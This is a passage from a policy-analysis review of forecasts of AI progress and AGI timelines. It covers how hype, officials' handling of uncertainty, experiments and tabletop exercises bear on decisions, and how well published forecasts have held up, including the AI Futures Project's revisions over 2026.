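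*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the most developed version. It distinguishes ordinary hype, which promises results soon and collapses when they fail to arrive, from deep hype, which promises that a technology will transform civilisation at some vague point in the long-term future. Nobody can check that promise now, so the excitement can last long enough to keep attracting investment. The promise is also vague about what AGI is, what it will be for and what it will be worth. On this account, venture capitalists fund the promise, the funding makes it look credible, and government regulation comes to seem obsolete given the scale of what is promised.

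The paper is theoretical and based on a selection of statements by AGI's promoters, so it can show that the pattern exists in how they talk, but not how much money or deregulation the talk produced. The theory also fits some forecasts much better than others. "AGI will change everything" can't be refuted, but Anthropic told the White House to expect Nobel-level AI by early 2027, which can be checked within months. A company interested only in sustaining belief would have done better to be less specific, though Anthropic still has some room to argue about definitions afterwards.

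On lobbying, *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* (Ruschemeier, 2026) argues that talk of an "AI race" has helped to weaken European rules, and that regulators increasingly depend on research by the companies they regulate. Ruschemeier also acknowledges the role of geopolitics, shifting majorities and economic trends. One of her examples shows how hard these causes are to separate. The EU was set to postpone its rules for high-risk AI partly because the private bodies responsible for writing technical standards had missed their August 2025 deadline, which might have happened without any talk of AGI.

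Suppose the charge is right and company leaders do gain from short timelines. What should an official then believe about AGI? Say she starts out giving AGI within five years a 30 percent chance. She thinks a chief executive who is raising money would predict it 90 percent of the time if it were coming and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. Hearing the prediction, she should move to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33 percent.

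A disinterested expert who would predict it 70 percent of the time if it were coming, and 20 percent if not, should raise her estimate from 30 percent to 60. The executive's interest makes the statement nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives her no reason to go below 30. The scientists' letter moves from discounting interested forecasts to something closer to counting them as evidence against what they predict when it treats the claims as baseless because of who made them. An interested forecast may still be right, and executives have seen training results that their critics haven't.

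When a source has an interest in what it forecasts, it is better to look for evidence that doesn't depend on that source, such as METR's measurements. One could also compare what a company tells different audiences. A company has reason to give investors an early date for a capability and the EU's AI Office a late one, so matching dates would be a modest reason to believe both. The AI Office can check whether they match, at least for companies that have signed the Code of Practice.

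### How often forecasts matter

In *Powerless Predictions*, written about a month after *AI 2027*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that sophisticated forecasts have barely affected policy strategy, even among the advocates who know the forecasters best. He thinks the usual worry, that forecasts have too much influence, is backwards. In his view, many people make forecasts and many draft policy, but almost nobody works out what the forecasts imply for political strategy.

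Leicht's evidence is a list of developments that AI safety advocates failed to anticipate in 2023 and 2024, although the forecasts of the time gave them good reason to. As AI became more valuable, governments grew less willing to restrain it, and France redirected a series of AI safety summits towards other aims. Advocates became associated with one party in the United States, and Biden's executive order on AI ended when that party lost power. Thresholds based on computing power became less precise, which contributed to the veto of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Some advocates lost credibility by exaggerating how soon people would misuse AI. Some policy professionals reply that the strategic work happens in private. Leicht doubts this because the resulting campaigns would have looked better informed and because safety advocates tend not to keep sensitive views private.

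The argument is persuasive about advocacy groups but weaker as a claim about policy in general. A month is too short to judge *AI 2027*, and a campaign can fail for reasons unrelated to foresight. The chip controls are also a fairly clear counterexample, if simple forecasts count. Buchanan and his colleagues relied on a single trend, without a scenario with monthly milestones, and had the authority to act on it. The forecasters Leicht discusses offer far more detail but mostly lack that authority.

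Leicht's remedy is for each organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. A group that expects job losses to come before other upheavals should ally itself with unions and prepare legislation now, because the political opportunity will open suddenly and close fast. A group that guesses wrong may become irrelevant, but Leicht accepts this because other groups will have bet on different predictions.

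The argument depends on that last condition. Suppose there are five organisations and five possible upheavals, each equally likely to come first. If every organisation prepares a little for all five, each might have a 5 percent chance of leading the debate when one comes, which gives about a 23 percent chance that at least one does. If each bets on a different upheaval, one will be right, and if that one has a 40 percent chance of leading, so does the field. But if all five read the same forecast and bet on the same upheaval, they will be right one time in five, so their chance can't exceed 20 percent, which is worse than if they had hedged. Leicht sees the risk of "strongly correlated decision-making", but a community that reads the same few forecasts is unusually exposed to it.

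The four episodes can't show how often forecasts matter, because they are well known for involving a forecast. Suppose governments made 500 decisions about AI and forecasts changed 10 of them. Journalists and campaigners made 8 of the 500 famous for involving a forecast, and forecasts changed 4 of those 8. Someone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that forecasts change half of all decisions, when the true figure is 2 percent.

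Looking only at well-known forecasts can also miss influential ones. Anyone searching official speeches for AGI dates would find von der Leyen's, where the forecast seems to have changed nothing, and could easily miss the chip controls, for which officials first cited nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Case studies are still good for tracing how a forecast reached a decision, and sometimes for ruling out its influence, as the dates do for Vance. To measure how often forecasts influence decisions, a researcher would have to choose the decisions before looking for the forecasts. They could start with every revision of the chip export rules since 2022, which is a manageable list, and check whether any forecast had changed in the months before each one.

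## Experiments and exercises on how people respond to forecasts

Experimenters can test how people respond to different forecasts, at least for small decisions, by randomly assigning people different information and comparing what they then believe or choose. Even a complete list of export-rule revisions wouldn't show what officials would have done with a different forecast. No public experiment has tested forecasts of AI's arrival on government officials or AI company staff. The closest evidence comes from officials judging other uncertain estimates and from members of the public reading about AI timelines.

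### How officials handle uncertain estimates

Suppose an official expects some AI capability in 10 years, with a standard deviation of 4 years, and then reads an independent forecast of 4 years. The official should weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance. If the forecast's standard deviation is also 4 years, the two count equally and the new estimate is 7 years. If the forecast's standard deviation is 12 years, it gets a tenth of the weight and the new estimate is 9.4 years. An official who moves to 7 years in both cases is ignoring how uncertain the forecast is.

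In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville looked for this mistake, which they call variance neglect, in 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly mid-level government staff, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Each participant assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, such as cash payments to families, on school enrolment. They then saw two hypothetical study results, with wide, narrow or no confidence intervals, and assigned probabilities again.

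Participants paid too little attention to the width of the intervals, and changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies a typical participant would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 percentage points, while an ideal reasoner with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. The participant's 95 percent interval would be too narrow, at 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Policymakers started out more certain than researchers despite knowing less about the programmes, but the two groups had similar biases.

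The 31 percent is a rough figure. Only 55 percent of responses fell between ignoring the new results and adopting them outright, and the evidence for variance neglect was significant in one version of the main test but not in another. Participants clearly noticed uncertainty when real money was involved. In one part of the study, 308 of them divided funds between two programmes and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Wider intervals cut the share for cash payments by 8.4 percentage points and raised the share for research by 5.7 points.

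Variance neglect could do more harm with forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because they are much more uncertain. But the participants were reading study results that came with standard statistics, and an official may treat experts' guesses about a unique event quite differently.

#### Numbers instead of words

Some intelligence agencies tell analysts to write "likely" instead of "65 percent", partly because they worry that a number makes a guess look scientific and so encourages officials to act on weak evidence. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, at two American colleges. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free three hostages, with the odds given in either words or percentages, and rated their support for each operation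 on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | Operations they judged | Change in support when odds were in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, National War College | Three operations with varying odds | −0.10 (not significant) |
| The same group | Hostage raid with middling odds | −0.92 |
| 199 officials, Air University | Hostage raid with middling odds | −0.81 |
| 1,458 online workers | Three operations with varying odds | −0.45 |

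The two groups of officials responded similarly to numbers when considering the same raid. The −0.92 is one of nine results for separate versions of the operations, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but the result was nearly the same for the Air University group. Seeing numbers probably made officials more cautious about this raid and had little effect on their views of the other operations. The Air University officials were also keener to wait for more information when they saw numbers, at 4.11 out of seven compared with 3.14 without them.

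Nobody has established why numerical probabilities made people more cautious, but it may be because people can multiply them. Analysts gave a 65 percent chance that the hostages were at the site, and an 80 percent chance of getting them out alive if they were, so the raid had a 52 percent chance of success. "Likely" and "very likely" sound much better than that. Caution isn't always an improvement, since it might also delay an expensive safeguard against a dangerous AI model.

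When officials made estimates themselves, they were less accurate on average if they used numbers instead of phrases. Friedman and colleagues asked 35 questions, five of them about future events, and had some officials answer in percentages and others choose from seven phrases. The percentage group's average error score was 14 percent worse, or 6 percent worse under a different method of converting phrases into numbers. This group chose extreme probabilities too often. The better half of the participants showed no significant difference between the two formats.

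Company staff who estimate for the EU's Code of Practice when their models will reach the next risk tier may give ranges that are too narrow. Training could help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved judgments of uncertainty in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

### Changing the date in an AI forecast

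In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang directly tested how people respond to AI timelines. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. In the readings, experts expected AI and robotics to be able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses.

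Reading any of the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology, compared with the control group, but didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, or more supportive of these policies, than forecasts with later dates.

If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people. The difference between two groups of that size on an evenly split yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect on policy support, but an early date could have raised support by a few percentage points without the researchers detecting it.

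UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a university news article, adds that only the 2060 date produced a statistically significant increase in worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more credible. This doesn't show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did, because one of two nearly equal effects can be statistically significant while the other isn't.

The early dates may not have been news to people. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a representative US survey from 2023, the median guess for AGI was two years away, excluding people who thought it would never come. Someone who already expected AGI in 2025 would hardly be alarmed by a warning about 2026. This could explain why the 2026 date had little effect, but not why the 2060 date raised worry. The same survey found widespread support for slowing advanced AI, so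 there may also have been fewer people left to persuade.

Many people probably take "AGI" to mean something less impressive than researchers do, however, so they may not have meant much by "two years". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026, the median member of the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability only by 2037. Experts expected this by 2030, and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, by 2028. The samples and questions differed, but it would be odd to expect AGI within two years in 2023 and then, in 2026, to think a much narrower ability was eleven years away.

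Zhang had found a similar pattern in three experiments before the current wave of AI. *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) summarises them and reports that warnings about automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. So campaigners who publish an early date to win support for regulation have little experimental evidence that this works. They could still argue that years of news coverage have effects that one short reading doesn't, or that a warning about 2026 would have seemed more credible once AI agents were doing days of software work.

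A revised forecast might also divide people. The Living Library's *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* describes a study in which people who strongly believed in man-made climate change revised their beliefs more when told that warming would be worse than scientists had thought, while sceptics revised theirs more when told it would be less severe. If people respond to AI forecasts in the same way, a series of revisions in both directions could widen the disagreement between two groups even if both had read all of them.

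#### People who work on AI

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest to an experiment on AI developers. Its participants needed a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work. They rated their agreement with statements, including some about how much of a priority AI should be, before and after a short reading on AI risk. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly.

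This is weak evidence about how people respond to timelines, because the readings presented arguments about risk and did not vary a forecast date. Experts have also often heard the arguments already, whereas a company's internal forecast can contain something new, such as results from last month's training run. An experiment that measures only beliefs would also miss how a forecast can coordinate people who privately doubt it.

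Researchers could measure decisions instead. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities. In one, they gave local leaders template reminder letters and evidence that such letters improve tax collection, then studied whether municipalities used the letters. The evidence influenced policy. A similar test for AI might give a large group of local governments the same security checklist, give half of them a forecast of AI-assisted cyberattacks as well, and count each half's security upgrades a year later.

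One experiment on AI forecasts may come closer to measuring behaviour. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) registers a randomised study of how beliefs about AI progress affect people's decisions about learning. The study is due to finish in September 2026, and the registration contains no results. The researchers kept the design private so that participants wouldn't find out about it.

### Scenarios and tabletop exercises

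A tabletop exercise is a role-playing game about a possible crisis. A facilitator assigns roles, such as the American president, the Chinese leadership and the heads of two AI companies, and describes the opening situation. In each round the players negotiate and announce what they will do. The facilitator then decides the results and starts the next round, set perhaps three months later. Afterwards everyone discusses what went wrong.

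The strongest argument for these exercises is that they can reveal real gaps in a government's plans, regardless of when the crisis is likely to happen or whether it ever will. Suppose that in the second round the player in charge of national security orders a company to stop training a model. If the company's head asks which law allows this and nobody at the table knows, the players have found such a gap.

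The AI Futures Project, which used tabletop exercises in preparing *AI 2027*, recommends a related written exercise. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. It claims that many proposals for handling AGI "fall apart" at this point, and that writers can use the problems they find to improve the proposal. For example, someone who proposes an international pause once AI does half of all AI research has to write the scene in which China is told that an American company has reached 50 percent, and explain who measured it and why China would believe them.

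In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project says that relying on a major actor to behave significantly against its own incentives counts against a plan but doesn't rule it out. One reader objected that governments don't reliably follow their incentives anyway, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. Another pointed out that every concrete scenario contains hidden assumptions about who has the authority to decide and who will obey.

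Scenario scrutiny is better at exposing bad policies than at supporting good ones. It requires only one story in which the proposal helps, and a talented writer can come up with one for almost any proposal. If the story depends on ten events, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the chance of all ten happening is about 11 percent. The proposal might fail in most of the other 89 percent of cases.

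*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* therefore recommends using software to generate thousands of scenarios and looking for policies that do well in almost all of them. This covers far more futures than exercises can, but the futures differ only in ways somebody thought to put into the model. Software can easily vary the growth of computing power a thousand times, but it would probably never produce the company head who asks which law applies, so planners could sensibly use both modeling and exercises.

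#### What participants' reports leave out

Organisers often judge an exercise by asking the players whether it was useful or changed their minds. The players may be inclined to say yes, because they gave up a day to attend and are answering their hosts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, has a similar limitation because it measures what people think of the risk just after an event on the subject. Neither kind of survey can show what people decide six months later.

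An exercise may change officials' decisions without improving them. One that ends in a devastating cyberattack will probably make officials keener to spend on cyber defence, and one about mass unemployment would make them keener to spend on retraining. Because the facilitator chooses the ending, the decisions improve only if officials had been spending too little on the problem the facilitator chose. We can't tell whether they had from players' reports of how they felt.

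Even a randomised test needs far more people than usually attend these exercises. In the pilot *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from an online forum's chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation, about half of them after reading about an AI crisis. If such estimates typically vary by 25 percentage points from person to person, the difference between two groups of 21 has a margin of error of about 15 points.

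A convincing test would give, say, 60 teams of officials the same planning problem. Half would play an exercise first, and half would spend the same day reading a briefing. Judges who didn't know which teams had played would then score the plans against several futures, including some unlike the one in the exercise. This would only test planning in a classroom, but it would show whether the exercise improved the plans, not just whether the officials enjoyed it.

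### How to present an AI forecast

These studies support giving officials a range instead of a single date, although officials will probably use the range less than they should. A median alone omits the number they most need, which is the probability that a capability will arrive by a given date. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2033 for some dangerous capability, but one gives it an 8 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and the other gives it 25 percent. By the cost-loss rule, a safeguard for 2028 that costs 15 percent of the loss it would prevent is worth buying under the second forecast but not the first.

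How a range is presented also affects how far people update. When Vivalt and Coville added the span containing the middle half of the results to a confidence interval, participants closed about 8 percentage points more of the gap between their own estimate and the new one. Adding this span may help reach people who ignore new forecasts, although a larger update isn't necessarily a more accurate one. For AGI, a forecaster could write "a quarter chance by 2030, a half by 2036 and three-quarters by 2050".

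In a follow-up with online workers, people judged precision better when they saw sample sizes than when they saw confidence intervals carrying the same information. An ideal reasoner would have paid 39.8 tokens for the most precise result and 4.9 for the least precise. Participants offered 22.4 and 17.4 when they saw confidence intervals, and 25.9 and 14.6 when they saw sample sizes. AGI forecasts have no real equivalent to a sample size, because even 2,000 surveyed experts may share the same errors.

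When a scenario has a year in its title, readers remember the year. One reader thought the AI Futures Project had told everyone there were only a year or two left. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the group had always given probabilities spread over several years. His own median had been 2028, and he recalled a co-author's as 2030 or 2032. The reader answered that many people think the group is highly confident in 2027 and suggested putting an up-to-date forecast on its front page, which is good advice for anyone who publishes a scenario.

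When forecasters have to use words instead of numbers, some words convey probability better than others. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built vocabularies of probability terms from evidence about how people interpret them. Readers understood these better than the official vocabularies of the UN's climate panel and of American and British intelligence. AI companies use terms such as "could" and "plausible", which don't belong to any such vocabulary.

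Forecasters should also say how firm a probability is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from the analyst's confidence in reaching it. One forecaster might give a capability a 30 percent chance by 2029 after years of stable test data, while another might give the same estimate a month before the first relevant test results arrive. An official with the second forecast has a good reason to wait for those results before spending anything.

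#### Forecasts with an "if" in them

None of these experiments compares conditional forecasts ("if we do X, then Y") with unconditional ones. The case for conditional forecasts comes from what an official has to decide. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted cyberattack is 30 percent if the government does nothing and 10 percent if it funds a defence programme. A forecaster who thinks there is a 75 percent chance of funding will publish

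0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15 percent.

A minister who reads "15 percent" may decide that the risk is tolerable and cancel the programme, which raises the risk to 30 percent. The forecast was accurate when it was made, but it would mislead the one reader who could act on it. Two conditional forecasts, 10 percent with the programme and 30 percent without, would show the minister how much the programme reduces the risk.

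Published AI forecasts are more often conditional on how AI develops than on what we do about it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates economic outcomes under modest, substantial and extreme AI progress. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. These estimates help a finance ministry see how much depends on AI's progress, but to choose a policy, the ministry also needs estimates for each scenario with and without that policy. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from GO-Science, provides only scenarios without the policy, leaving out any UK intervention so that officials can add their own.

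Conditional forecasts need careful wording. If someone asks for the chance of an attack "if Parliament passes an emergency AI law", a good forecaster may give a higher probability than they would without the law, because Parliament would probably pass one only after alarming news. The law would then look like a cause of the danger it was responding to. It is better to ask how likely an attack would be if Parliament passed the law next month with everything else as it is today.

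Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because only one of the conditions comes true. If the government funds the programme, nobody will find out whether the 30 percent forecast for not funding it was right. A forecaster who favours a policy could exaggerate the danger of rejecting it, and nobody could check that forecast if the government adopted the policy. Officials can partly guard against this by asking several forecasters who disagree about the policy, and by keeping every forecast so that they can at least score the ones whose condition came true.

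## Track records and the dispute over using forecasts in policy

By late 2026, several groups had kept enough old AI forecasts to start scoring them. Most of the forecasts that can be checked so far are about test scores and revenue a year or two ahead. The dispute over whether governments should rely on forecasts is mostly about forecasts of AGI and the catastrophes that might follow it, and none of those forecasts can be checked yet.

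### Eighteen months of progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups, and his own, with actual progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly expected it a little too soon. His rule of thumb is that what leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

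Many of Todd's figures come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). He joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast faster progress than most of its members.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
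| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

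The worst miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one such problem.

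Todd's scoring has a bias that he doesn't correct for. In October 2026, an end-of-year forecast could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. Suppose that five of a panel's ten forecasts for December will turn out too low and five too high. By October, progress may have passed four of the low ones, so a scorer would find four errors, all in the same direction. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies, for example, may yet turn out too high.

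The questions also overlap. If AI improves faster than expected for a single reason, forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too slow, which is closer to one mistake than to three. But neither problem can explain the size of the largest misses. Todd expected 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI got within three points of that more than three years early.

The verdict on company leaders has the weakest support. Something that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long as predicted, and the delay is "a little" only because the forecast was short. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, scores the leaders much more harshly. By September it had settled five well-known predictions and judged that four had missed, including Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and Altman's that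 AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so it will find more exaggeration than a fair sample would. The two verdicts are compatible, since the website counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss and Todd would call it a near miss.

#### Were almost all forecasters too slow?

Todd's "almost everyone" leaves out a group that did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who forecast AI results for the end of 2025 about a year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, which was higher than Todd's later forecast for 2026, and the actual result was 40.7 percent. They were also nearly right on a test of machine-learning research, too low on tests of hacking and computer use, and slightly too high on a test of fixing real software.

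These forecasters weren't typical, since most had some experience in AI and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Yet even they expected the leading companies' annualised revenue to reach only $16 billion, when it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem, predicting 2 percent when the figure was about 0.6 percent.

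Part of the revenue error came from old data. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from the previous August, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling even the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem in spring 2026. It told its panel that AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80 percent reliability, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials using a published forecast should therefore check what information about current AI capabilities it was based on, because that information can be badly out of date within a month.

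An older tournament supports Todd's ranking of superforecasters, but only on AI. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast a range of risks and technologies, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what AI achieved on four measures, compared with 24.6 percent from experts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

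Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about clean energy, so the superforecasters were not simply sceptical of new technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, experts expected 0.60 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a formula that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no sign that it beat the formula. For the next year or two, a minister may do about as well by extending the trend as by consulting a panel of experts, provided that the trend line starts from current data.

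### Accuracy on AGI

There is little sign so far that people who forecast test scores well can also predict when AGI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later.

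According to Epoch AI, someone can expect AGI late either because they expect test scores to rise slowly, or because they expect scores to rise quickly but doubt that the tests measure much that matters. If scores rise quickly for a year, that is evidence against the first view but little evidence against the second.

No forecast of AGI itself has resolved. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts looked just like non-experts' forecasts and earlier failed predictions.

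The short-run record is still useful for testing particular arguments. If a researcher predicted AGI in the 2070s because they expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a famous open problem, and AI has already solved it, that argument has failed and the researcher needs a different one to support the 2070s date.

#### What "2050" means

The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report gives median AGI dates of 2050 for the panel's experts and 2047 for its superforecasters. The milestone is very broad. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. More than half of the panel must also agree that this has happened.

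The dates are conditional, too. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree on AGI's existence before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if it does. Combining the two medians as if they were one person's view gives

0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent

by 2050, and the chance reaches 50 percent only in about 2057. In the other direction, the experts gave a quarter of the conditional probability to dates up to 2039, so there is about a 20 percent chance of AGI by then. A defence ministry ordering ships would probably care more about that 20 percent than about either median.

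### A forecast that moved four times

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts often enough to show how much an AI timeline can move within a year. Its dates moved later in 2025. Sarma and colleagues record Kokotajlo shifting from about 2027 to about 2030. The project's dates then moved earlier again.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
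| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The standard for a superhuman AI researcher is higher, because the company would have to prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The November change is therefore larger than it looks in the table.

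*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to new METR data. The length of tasks AI could complete seemed to be doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the new pace. So about a third of his 18-month revision may have come from his judgment of one model rather than from the trend.

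*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a simpler method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The method assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially, where *u* is the speed-up factor. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months for *u* − 1, and a speed-up of 20 when an automated coder arrives. *u* − 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

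The answer depends heavily on how much AI speeds up work today, which is hard to measure. METR's study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about 4 times, but they may well have exaggerated.

| Speed-up today | Months until it reaches 20 | Automated coder |
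|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 13 | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that this method, the METR trend and a third method based on revenue all gave similar dates. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because the same person chose the inputs to all three. The group acknowledges that it may have been biased towards confirming its existing views.

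The November revision came after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

These revisions show the danger of tying a plan to the median. A ministry that rewrote its plans around Kokotajlo's median date would have started over at least three times in a year. His August range, from a 10 percent chance by January 2027 to a 90 percent chance by April 2030, would have been much steadier to plan around because it contains all his earlier 2026 medians. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The revisions don't show that the group forecasts badly, since someone who ignored the evidence of 2026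 would have done worse.

The August update also changed what the forecasts assume. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group had been unclear about whether it was allowing for governments slowing AI down, and decided that future forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A legislator deciding whether to slow AI down can use such a forecast as the "if we do nothing" case, but shouldn't read it as a prediction.

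#### The scenario against events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in their group's scenario, *AI 2027*. The August update raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. The clearest misses were about people and governments. The scenario had the Chinese state merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and the public becoming much more concerned about AI, and neither seems to have happened.

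Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same pattern in Kokotajlo's older scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, where the technical forecasts mostly held up and the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo worries that forecasters earned their reputations on questions that are becoming less important, because politics and the economy increasingly determine how AI will go. A government can commission decent forecasts of what models will do next year, but it also needs forecasts of how its own voters and Beijing will react, which have a much worse record.

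### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments acting on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't mind such forecasts as academic work and think they may help companies, but they argue that governments have to justify policies to the people those policies harm. If a government restricts the open release of AI models because of an estimated 10 percent chance of extinction, the developers who lose out can fairly ask where the 10 percent came from.

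On their account, the forecaster can answer in three ways. One is to count past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. This works less well the less the event resembles past ones, and nothing in history resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. People have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but these provide almost no evidence about whether anyone will build such a machine or control it.

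Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

The forecaster then has only personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. After months of trying to persuade each other, the quarter of AI experts with the highest estimates and the quarter of superforecasters with the lowest still gave estimates that differed by a factor of at least 100.

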